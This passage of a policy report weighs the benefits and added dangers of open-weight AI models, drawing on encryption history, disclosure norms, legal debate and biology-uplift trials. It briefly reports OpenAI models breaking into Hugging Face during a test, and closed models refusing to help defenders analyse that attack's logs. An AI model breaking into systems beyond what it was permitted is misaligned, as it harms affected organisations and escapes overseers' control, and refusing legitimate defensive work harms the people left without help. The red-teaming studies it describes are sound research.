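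The University of Oxford (2022) published a strong rebuttal. Google had begun clearing outdated and low-quality apps out of its store at about the same time, and more than 116,000 disappeared in one day, nearly two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, whose apps had to obey the same law, shrank only from 2.03 million apps to 1.96 million over the summer. Downloads from Google's store rose by about 16% in the year to the end of 2018.

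The disappearances are therefore poor evidence about the law. A seminar abstract for the same study, University of Cambridge's *GDPR and the lost generation of innovative apps*, also acknowledges that people had used the apps that left very little. The fall in new apps matters more, but Google's stricter reviews could explain part of that too. The most convincing evidence is a survey of 650 German developers, whose answers cannot be explained by Google's clear-out. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law evidently prevented some products, but nobody has a reliable estimate of their value.

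### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials feared that foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence.

Companies could usually export only weak encryption, with keys 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 a student, Ian Goldberg, found a key in three and a half hours by trying values on about 250 computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so at the same rate a search through every 128-bit key would take trillions of times longer than the universe has existed. Foreign customers so had good reason to buy from someone else. The rules made an exception for most other software if foreign companies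 already offered the same thing, but not for encryption.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for email. Copies soon appeared abroad, and prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program as a book, because US export controls did not cover printed material. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

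In April 1993 the government announced a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police decrypt them. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data the police needed to identify the right key, so they could encrypt their calls without the police being able to decrypt them. Few people wanted a telephone with a government-held key anyway, and the project collapsed.

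### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the government controlled encryption but not hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. He wrote a short program called Snuffle that turned any suitable hash function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him he would need a licence to publish the program, his instructions, and the academic paper about it, although it later withdrew its claim over the paper. He sued in February 1995.

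In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules were a prior restraint, meaning they required official permission before publication. Officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason or delay indefinitely by referring an application to the president, and applicants had no right to go to court.

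The court withdrew the decision later in 1999 to rehear the case with more judges, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, though supporters often say the case established that code is speech. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 Bernstein lost what remained of the case because he no longer had standing to sue. The new rules, issued in January 2000, let companies export most consumer products with strong encryption after a review, and let programmers publish source code if they notified the government. Pressure from American companies that were losing foreign sales probably contributed to the change at least as much as the lawsuit did.

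The restrictions did damage long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the deliberately weak keys of the 1990s, because engineers had never removed them from the software.

### A precedent for open models?

Supporters of open models see the same mistakes in proposals to restrict weights. Officials overestimated their ability to contain something people could copy, foreign developers supplied it anyway, and honest users ended up less secure. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits the government's power to restrict open models.

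The lesson about foreign supply applies well to open models, since Chinese companies publish weights too. But encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, while a capable model can do part of an attacker's work, such as finding a way into a hospital's computers. A gang that hides its plans with encryption still has to carry out the robbery itself, and the police have other ways to catch it. In 2020, for example, French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and the messages led to thousands of arrests.

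Publication also affects the two technologies differently. Cryptographers design encryption to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key, so publishing the method lets others find its weaknesses without exposing anyone's messages. An open-weight model's safeguards have no secret key to protect them after publication.

### Disclosing software flaws

People who find security flaws in software must also decide whether to publish the details, which attackers can use, or tell only the manufacturer, which may do nothing while attackers find the flaw for themselves. In the 1990s many researchers lost patience with manufacturers and adopted full disclosure, publishing all the details immediately.

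Most security researchers now prefer coordinated disclosure. Google's Project Zero, for example, privately reports a flaw to the manufacturer and gives it 90 days to fix it. If the manufacturer meets the deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the update. If the manufacturer misses it, the team normally publishes anyway. The deadline is seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

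The threat of publication seems to make manufacturers fix flaws faster. The economist Ashish Arora and his colleagues estimated in 2010 that disclosing a flaw made the manufacturer about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Project Zero reported that in 2021 manufacturers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found, down from about 80 in 2018.

Keeping a flaw secret indefinitely can cause serious harm. The US National Security Agency knew of a serious flaw in Windows for years and used it for spying. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and a month later a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's stolen attack tool. In May, attackers used the tool in WannaCry, which the United States blamed on North Korea. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Openness alone would not have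 protected the hospitals, which had not installed the fix in the two months it had been available.

The compromise works because secrecy has a deadline and somebody can use the time to remove the danger. Commey's idea of giving defenders a model before releasing it to the public follows the same logic. But a flaw loses most of its value to attackers once people have fixed it, while a model can keep finding flaws that nobody knew about. Even the existing deadlines have become harder to meet, since AI models in 2026 have been finding flaws faster than people can fix them.

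### Are weights speech?

American courts have not decided whether the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. If it does, a law requiring a licence to publish them would face the same objections as the encryption rules.

Most legal analysts doubt that weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas even an expert cannot read a list of billions of numbers. Weights mainly control what a machine does. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that a padlock is not speech, even though giving someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also conclude that sharing weights is conduct rather than speech.

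The security engineer Alec Muffett answered Rozenshtein with "Poppycock" and predicted that people would soon print weights on T-shirts, as protesters had done with a short encryption program in the 1990s. The comparison helps Rozenshtein's case more than Muffett's. Snuffle filled fewer than four pages, while the larger Apertus model would need about 70 million shirts at 1,000 numbers per shirt, and nobody could learn anything by reading them.

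A more serious argument concerns what models produce. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that companies' choices about training and guardrails are a form of editorial control. The law professor Peter Salib replies that a chatbot's answers are not protected speech because they express neither the developer's thoughts nor the user's, though he accepts that rules on tools for speech deserve some scrutiny. Even if people have a right to receive a model's answers, they can get them from a closed model, so that right does not clearly include access to the weights. Rozenshtein concedes that a restriction might be unconstitutional if it actually stopped people from using models.

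The Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version of a program, because Bernstein's case did not involve any. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reasonably compares weights to object code, but incorrectly says that the court declined to protect it.

Even if a court agreed that model weights are speech, it might still uphold restrictions on releasing them. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The usual protections, which the Ninth Circuit listed, are a short, fixed time limit for the decision, prompt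 review by a court, and a burden of proof on the government. These would be sensible even if the Constitution did not require them, because they would also limit officials' power to block a release for political reasons.

A law that made AI research secret would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. American law may therefore give more protection to a paper explaining how to train a dangerous model than to the model's weights. This would match the difference in risk, because someone with only the paper would still have to pay to train the model.

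## What are the arguments for open access to capable language models?

Publishing weights has practical benefits, whether or not courts treat weights as speech. Supporters of open models point to lower prices, more competition, independent research, more control for users and better defence against hackers. Some of these benefits exist only if developers publish weights, but few depend on the newest and most capable models.

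### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, while the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models, Microsoft published the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia and Meta, and none sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 235 companies by 2 August. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that refused, and it published its own reply.

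The signatories make all five arguments. They also concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Even so, they ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms". The concession weakens this permissive approach, because once a published model had demonstrably done harm, a government could restrict later models but could not recall that one.

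Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. It also plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open models, according to a report in the Chinese business press, *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026). Meta's free models undercut the subscriptions that its rivals sell. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, so it wants those models to be cheap. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to go public, so good free models threaten its income.

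OpenAI was in the same position as Anthropic, and 吕, writing the day after the letter appeared, gave this as the reason OpenAI had not signed. OpenAI then signed. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may have feared government control over which models companies can offer. Signing also required little of OpenAI and Google, because the letter does not commit anyone to publish anything. Since observers could find a commercial motive both for signing and for not signing, the motives are a poor guide to whether the arguments are right.

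### An attack on precaution

A year earlier, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) had argued against precaution more directly. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-OSS, its first open language model in five years, and two days later released GPT-5, a more capable closed model. Meta, which had long championed open models, had delayed its largest one and suggested that it might keep future ones closed. The essay described an emerging, unspoken consensus that companies should release models that are behind the frontier and keep their best ones closed.

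The essay argues that the evidence of catastrophic risk is too weak to justify restricting open models. Banks can also reduce the risk by blocking criminals' payments, and suppliers can do so by controlling the ingredients of weapons. Licensing and liability rules fall hardest on open developers, who cannot control what happens to a model after release. The essay therefore proposes that governments permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if its risk is unacceptable and a less burdensome measure could not deal with it. Any restriction would need evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence.

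This position is more moderate than the title suggests. The author accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. He or she would let governments require outside tests and a written justification before release. The developer would then supply much of the evidence, as under a moderate precautionary rule.

The demand for confidence is harder to defend. When experts are unsure of an estimate, the danger may be greater or smaller than they think, and if better evidence is coming, that is a reason to delay a release that nobody can undo. The evidence has also changed since the essay said that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Less than eleven months later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, using previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted one of those models,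 an unreleased prototype, which it could not have done if the weights had been published.

### Cheaper and wider use

Anyone can run a published model and sell access to it, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of renting chips. If open models are good enough for most tasks, customers save money and more people can afford to use AI.

Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes the best estimate of the savings, which comes from a study by the researchers Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. They examined data from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. A million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, cost an average of $0.23 on open models and $1.86 on closed ones. Open models scored about 90% as well as a new closed model and usually caught up within 13 weeks.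 Even so, customers sent almost 80% of their tokens to closed models. Nagle and Yue calculated that customers would have cut their spending by more than 70% if they had switched wherever a better open model was available. Across a world market of about $35 billion, that comes to roughly $25 billion a year.

OpenRouter handles only about 1% of that market, and the estimate leaves out the cost of switching. Suppose a company had to spend $100,000 to rebuild and retest its software. At a saving of $1.63 per million tokens, it would recover the money after about 61 billion tokens, which would take about five weeks at 50 billion tokens a month or five years at one billion a month.

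Open weights do not guarantee a low price either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running several models through the same set of tests. The open Kimi K3 cost $2,437, against $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But xAI's closed Grok 4.5 cost $640, slightly less than the open GLM-5.2 at $712. Competition among closed models can evidently lower prices too.

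It is less clear how far low prices widen use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But the study compared different models, and the cheap ones were often worse, so it does not show how use would change if a good model became cheaper.

### Competition and concentrated power

One argument for open access is that it limits the power of the companies that train advanced models. If these models become hard to do without, and the very few companies that can afford to train them keep the weights private, everyone else will have to accept those companies' prices, rules and refusals. AI Frontiers calls this "digital feudalism", because businesses would have to rent their tools from a handful of firms. Published weights give customers an alternative and let new companies build products without training their own models.

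Customers have in fact moved. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. (Total traffic grew so fast that the use of those closed models still rose nearly fortyfold.)

Krikorian (2026) writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the revenue. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter. He thinks power is passing to the software around the model, which determines what the model can access, retain and do. He compares customers to farmers who own their tractors but whose manufacturer controls the tractors' software.

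Taboga reaches a similar conclusion about profits. Most customers buy a complete service, with search, tools, servers, support and legal guarantees, and publishing a model's weights provides none of these. Moonshot ran short of computers within days of announcing Kimi K3 and had to stop taking new subscribers. Around the time of the announcement, shares in the rival Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, while futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5% and 2%. Other news was moving markets on the same days, and those futures may trade too little for their prices to be reliable. Still, investors do not seem to have expected Kimi K3 to ruin the leading American companies.

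The most serious objection is that people who use open weights still depend on whoever trains the next model. They can keep an old copy, but they cannot make a company publish its successor. AI Frontiers concedes that only a few rich firms may be willing to give frontier models away, perhaps only temporarily. Some open developers may also depend on the closed companies they compete with. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied training Kimi K3 on such data.

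The letter's signatories warn that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". A popular open model can be one too. Tse and colleagues point out that if many products use the same open model, they all share its flaws.

### Scrutiny and safety research

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. They need to observe and change those calculations, which outsiders usually cannot do with a closed model. People who have the weights can also check a developer's claims and attack the model with the same tools that criminals would use. None of them needs the developer's permission, so many more people can do the work.

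The signatories compare this with open-source software, in which anyone can find a fault and repair it. The comparison is only partly right, because weights are unreadable and researchers have to discover a model's faults by experiment. And if they find that an open model will help with something dangerous, people who want that help can keep the old version even after a repaired one is released.

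A developer that keeps its models closed can still give selected researchers access. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI arranged for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to assess how its models had behaved. Invited researchers can study models more capable than any the public can download. But the developer decides whom to invite and on what terms, so researchers who expect their findings to embarrass it may not get access.

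Some research requires more than a model's weights. Scientists who want to trace a model's behaviour back to its training will learn more from a fully open model such as Apertus than from a stronger model released only as weights.

### Control by the user

An organisation that holds a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, adapt it and keep it. It doesn't have to rely on a supplier's promises about privacy, and no supplier can cut off its access. In June 2026, export controls cut off Anthropic's customers from two models for nearly three weeks (length from Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*).

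People adapt models when they can. According to AI Frontiers, by August 2025 developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of the French company Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These versions cover far more languages and specialised tasks than one company would probably serve, though the counts do not show how many of them people use.

The main objection is that few organisations can exercise this control. Taboga notes that turning weights into a working service takes expensive chips, specialist staff, testing and monitoring. A small clinic would probably rent an open model from a hosting company and would have to trust that company with its records. The clinic could still change hosts and keep the same model, which is an advantage over using a closed one. Many banks and hospitals also want a supplier that is legally responsible when something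 goes wrong, and a downloaded model does not come with one.

### Tools for defenders

The defensive argument for open access is that criminals already use AI and ignore terms of use, so the people who protect computer systems need tools that are at least as good. It assumes that defenders would benefit more than attackers if everyone had such tools.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe defends that assumption in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can look for flaws in it before release. A skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so he thinks such a team has less to gain from AI. He adds that criminals have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years without transforming their operations.

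Saxe concludes from this that companies should offer their best hacking abilities widely through closed models, with monitoring and quick action against abuse, because attackers would avoid a monitored service and defenders would have no reason to. This is a good argument for generous closed access, but not for publishing weights, which he admits can "give attackers more capability in the shadows". He still wants American companies to publish stronger models, because he fears that democracies will otherwise run their computer systems on Chinese ones, which he considers a greater danger than the help to attackers.

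Saxe's evidence about attackers may become outdated. He wrote on 1 July, and that same month the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack. His argument also applies more to skilled attackers than to unskilled ones, who have more to gain from a capable model. Anthropic's Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Nobody has measured the effects well enough to settle which side benefits more.

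Supporters of open models often cite the attack on Hugging Face. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company using the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said they let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026) calls the attack a clear example of why open models make defence easier.

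Hugging Face makes a narrower claim. The open model, GLM-5.2, clearly sped up the investigation, but the company does not credit it with detecting or stopping the attack. Hugging Face's own monitoring system, which uses unnamed language models to sort through alarms, had already flagged the intrusion. Staff turned to GLM-5.2 afterwards, when closed models refused to analyse the record of the attack. It helped them work out the order of events, identify the passwords and other credentials that the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They kept those credentials on their own machines throughout the analysis.

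OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models. If Hugging Face had belonged to it before the attack, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, but it would have had to send the stolen credentials to another company. *SEC536*, from the security trainers at SANS, advises defenders to test an open model in advance, because an exception process is no substitute for a tool they have already tried. The case is good evidence for that advice but much weaker evidence that open weights help defenders on balance, since attackers can download GLM-5.2 too.

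### Which benefits need the newest weights?

GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face, although it was about a month old and scored roughly five points below the best closed model on a standard index of ability. The other benefits of open access also vary in how much they depend on the newest weights.

| Benefit | Would an older open model provide it? | Would a closed model provide it? |
|---|---|---|
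| Low prices | For most tasks | Yes, if several companies compete |
| A check on the leading companies' power | Only if it is close behind | Partly, if customers can switch easily |
| Research on a model's internal workings | For much of it, but not for abilities that only the newest models have | Yes, for researchers with special access |
| Privacy | Yes, if it can do the task | Only if the user trusts the supplier |
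| Adaptation to local languages | Usually | Only as far as the supplier allows |
| Protection against being cut off | Yes | No |
| Defence against hackers | Often, depending on the attackers' tools | Yes, for defenders with access, but with less privacy |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes keeping less capable models open, to preserve local use, adaptation and research, and closing only the most capable ones. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous.

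An older model is a good substitute only if developers keep releasing newer ones. A hospital could do a great deal with the open models of 2026, but in 2030 it would not want to be limited to them. The important measure is how far open models lag behind closed ones. They have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's publication *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking abilities at six to seven months in October.

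A longer lag between closed and open models would do little harm to most private or local uses. It would hold back both attackers and defenders who rely on open models, though defenders could apply for access to a better closed model. A small organisation whose application was delayed or rejected would still be held back, and the lag would not slow attackers who can steal a closed model or get round its safeguards.

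If the gap between open models and the best closed models grew from four months to a year, it would harm competition most. A company that builds on open weights has to compete with firms that can use the best closed model immediately, so many of its customers would have good reason to leave.

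## What danger do open weights add, and how can it be measured?

A release is dangerous to the extent that it lets people do harm they could not have done without it. Publishing a model that can explain how a poison works adds little danger if books in any library explain it too. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much risk a release adds. For biological weapons, one of the dangers that worry them most, the best evidence is from mid-2025 and already out of date.

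### Why open release might be worse

The argument against publishing a very capable model's weights starts from the fact that the developer can no longer withdraw the model, keep its safeguards in place or see how people use it. A company that runs a closed model may notice a customer asking about one pathogen for weeks, but the developer of an open model would not see those questions and could not trace the misuse to anyone after an attack. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so one company's release may weaken another's safeguards.

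The last step in the argument is that some abilities help attackers more than defenders. Otherwise, the earlier steps would matter much less. Anthropic's Dario Amodei applied this step to biology in his July post on open models. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply covid-19 vaccines. A vaccine takes longer to deploy than a software fix, which a company can send out within hours, because it needs trials, factories and people willing to take it.

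Amodei does not conclude that governments should ban open models. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States, which they could do whether or not they publish the weights. A ban on American businesses using Chinese open models, which officials were reportedly considering, would not stop terrorists either, since it would apply only to legitimate businesses. He instead wants mandatory tests of both open and closed models, covering hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). He wants these tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous, and thinks they would have to be global, with China taking part.

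This is a reasonable proposal. A mandatory test could stop some dangerous releases, but a model that passed might still be dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

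### Compared with what?

The usual measure of added danger is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made it central to the debate. The 25 authors, some of whom worked for Meta, GitHub or Hugging Face, proposed six questions about any suspected misuse:

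1. Who would misuse the model, and how?
2. How great is the risk without open models?
3. What already protects people against it?
4. How much do open models add, given those protections?
5. How easily could people build new protections?
6. What does the analysis assume, and how uncertain is it?

They checked seven earlier studies against these questions and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said those six studies had not shown that open models increased the risk, but did not say the studies were wrong.

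Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of using open models to find security flaws automatically to be low at the time, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image generator to a particular victim and run it on a laptop, and people had already done so.

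They also acknowledged that marginal risk alone cannot decide whether to release a model. The framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it misses dangers nobody has thought of yet. By 2026 marginal risk was standard enough that Bengio and colleagues presented it as one way for governments to judge open releases, though they call it complex in practice.

One difficulty is choosing the baseline. Suppose that 5% of people who attempt some dangerous task succeed with the internet alone, that better tools raise this share, and that a new open model would raise it to 11%.

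| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | 5% | 6 percentage points |
| The best existing open model | 8% | 3 percentage points |
| A closed model whose safeguards people can get round | 10% | 1 percentage point |

A developer who wants to publish could truthfully report the last figure, and a critic the first. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), companies do use different baselines, and the industry has not agreed on a common one.

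The baseline also changes with what other developers do. If a rival publishes an equally capable model a week earlier, the new model's marginal risk falls to zero, although the model itself has not changed. Every developer then has a reason to let someone else release first, and the least careful developer makes everyone else's releases look harmless. Better safeguards on closed models raise the new model's marginal risk. If closed-model companies blocked this misuse completely, the last row would no longer apply, and the new model would add at least three points instead of one.

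Marginal risk is still a reasonable measure for a single decision. If thousands of people already have an equally dangerous model, withholding another one does little good. The measure becomes a problem when a company or government applies it to every release in a long series.

### Twenty-four small steps

Suppose that the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 0.1% a year. A rule allows any release that raises this chance by no more than a tenth of its current level. The first release raises it to 0.11%, which looks tolerable. If developers publish eight such models a year, then after three years the annual chance is

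0.1% × 1.1²⁴ ≈ 0.98%,

or nearly ten times what it was, and no developer has broken the rule. If the rule had instead forbidden any release that took the risk above twice its original level, it would have stopped the eighth model.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that small marginal risks could add up until a developer inadvertently released something unacceptably dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls justifying each open-weight release by comparison with the previous one a "slippery slope" and bad policy.

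The example assumes that defences stay the same. If people improved them enough to cut the risk by a tenth after each release, each release and improvement together would multiply the risk by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After 24 releases, the annual chance would be about 0.08%, slightly lower than at the start. Kapoor and colleagues' fifth question, about new protections, can therefore matter as much as the fourth. Amodei's worry about biology is that protection there improves slowly.

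A fixed baseline avoids the accumulation, but someone has to estimate it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk without any language models as its baseline, and estimates it from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgment. This works fairly well for common crimes, but biological attacks have been so rare that the estimate depends mostly on judgment.

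### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing GPT-OSS in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible at tasks relevant to biological threats and hacking. The assumed attacker had technical experts and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

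In biology, they compared the misused copy with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and with three Chinese open models. It scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it was one point ahead. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the copy scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek R1, an open model. Without the extra training and web browsing, GPT-OSS had little or no lead over the best open models on most tests.

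Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the misused copy fell short of "High".

This was a better test than checking how often the published version refuses harmful requests, because it estimated what an attacker could turn the model into. But the researchers did not give the Chinese models the same malicious training, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and probably overstated what GPT-OSS added. The tests also measured the models' answers, not what a person could do with those answers in a laboratory.

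### 153 novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). That summer, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether such a model would help a beginner in the laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. For eight weeks they worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease.

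The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions, so they are a fair stand-in for an open model without safeguards.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. More AI users succeeded at growing human cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

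Experts had expected much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. Their median forecast was that 27% of AI users would finish the core tasks, and the virologists among them predicted 40%. They also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among those who answered again after learning the result, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

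AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems, some taking up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also tried. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If closed models were that easy to misuse in 2025, open weights could not have added much to the danger. They would add more now if companies have since made their safeguards much stronger.

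Many people attributed the gap between the two studies to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that biologists acquire only by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI users' conversations and notebooks from the trial and found another cause. In a DNA assembly task, the original analysis had counted 56 AI users as requesting the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. But many had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate among people who used the right materials and method could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) under the original count.

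The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Nobody can know whether the participants who went wrong would have succeeded with better advice, but the finding weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, which is that beginners failed because even good advice can't replace practice.

### What a null result from 2025 can show

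Even for the models it tested, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing them, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect, rising to 73% if AI had tripled the odds.

Suppose that before the trial someone thought it equally likely that AI had no effect and that it doubled the odds. With no effect, a trial like this finds no significant difference about 95% of the time. With doubled odds, it still finds none 64% of the time. After the result, the probability that AI doubled the odds is therefore

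0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40,

down from 0.50. If the alternative was that AI tripled the odds, the same calculation takes the probability from 0.50 to about 0.22. So the trial is good evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. (The exact figures, which slightly favoured the group without AI, would lower both numbers somewhat further.)

The trial also shows that a model can score higher than experts on a written test and still give a beginner little help in the lab. That should make people cautious about treating a high test score in 2026 as proof of danger.

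The trial cannot show that the models of late 2026 are as unhelpful as the ones it tested. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Open models are about four months behind closed ones, so the best open models in December 2026 are roughly level with the closed models of August 2026, a year after the trial ended. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who would recognise bad advice more often and might benefit from AI sooner than beginners do.

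Newer evidence is mixed. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions are no longer informative, and that recent progress has been concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think matter for real-world risk. But in *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning DNA-assembly experiments, even GPT-6 Astra passed only 27% of the tasks that required a complete laboratory procedure, and it failed to solve 14 of 50 after ten attempts at each. Its plans often failed narrowly, because of errors that an experienced biologist would catch but a beginner would probably miss.

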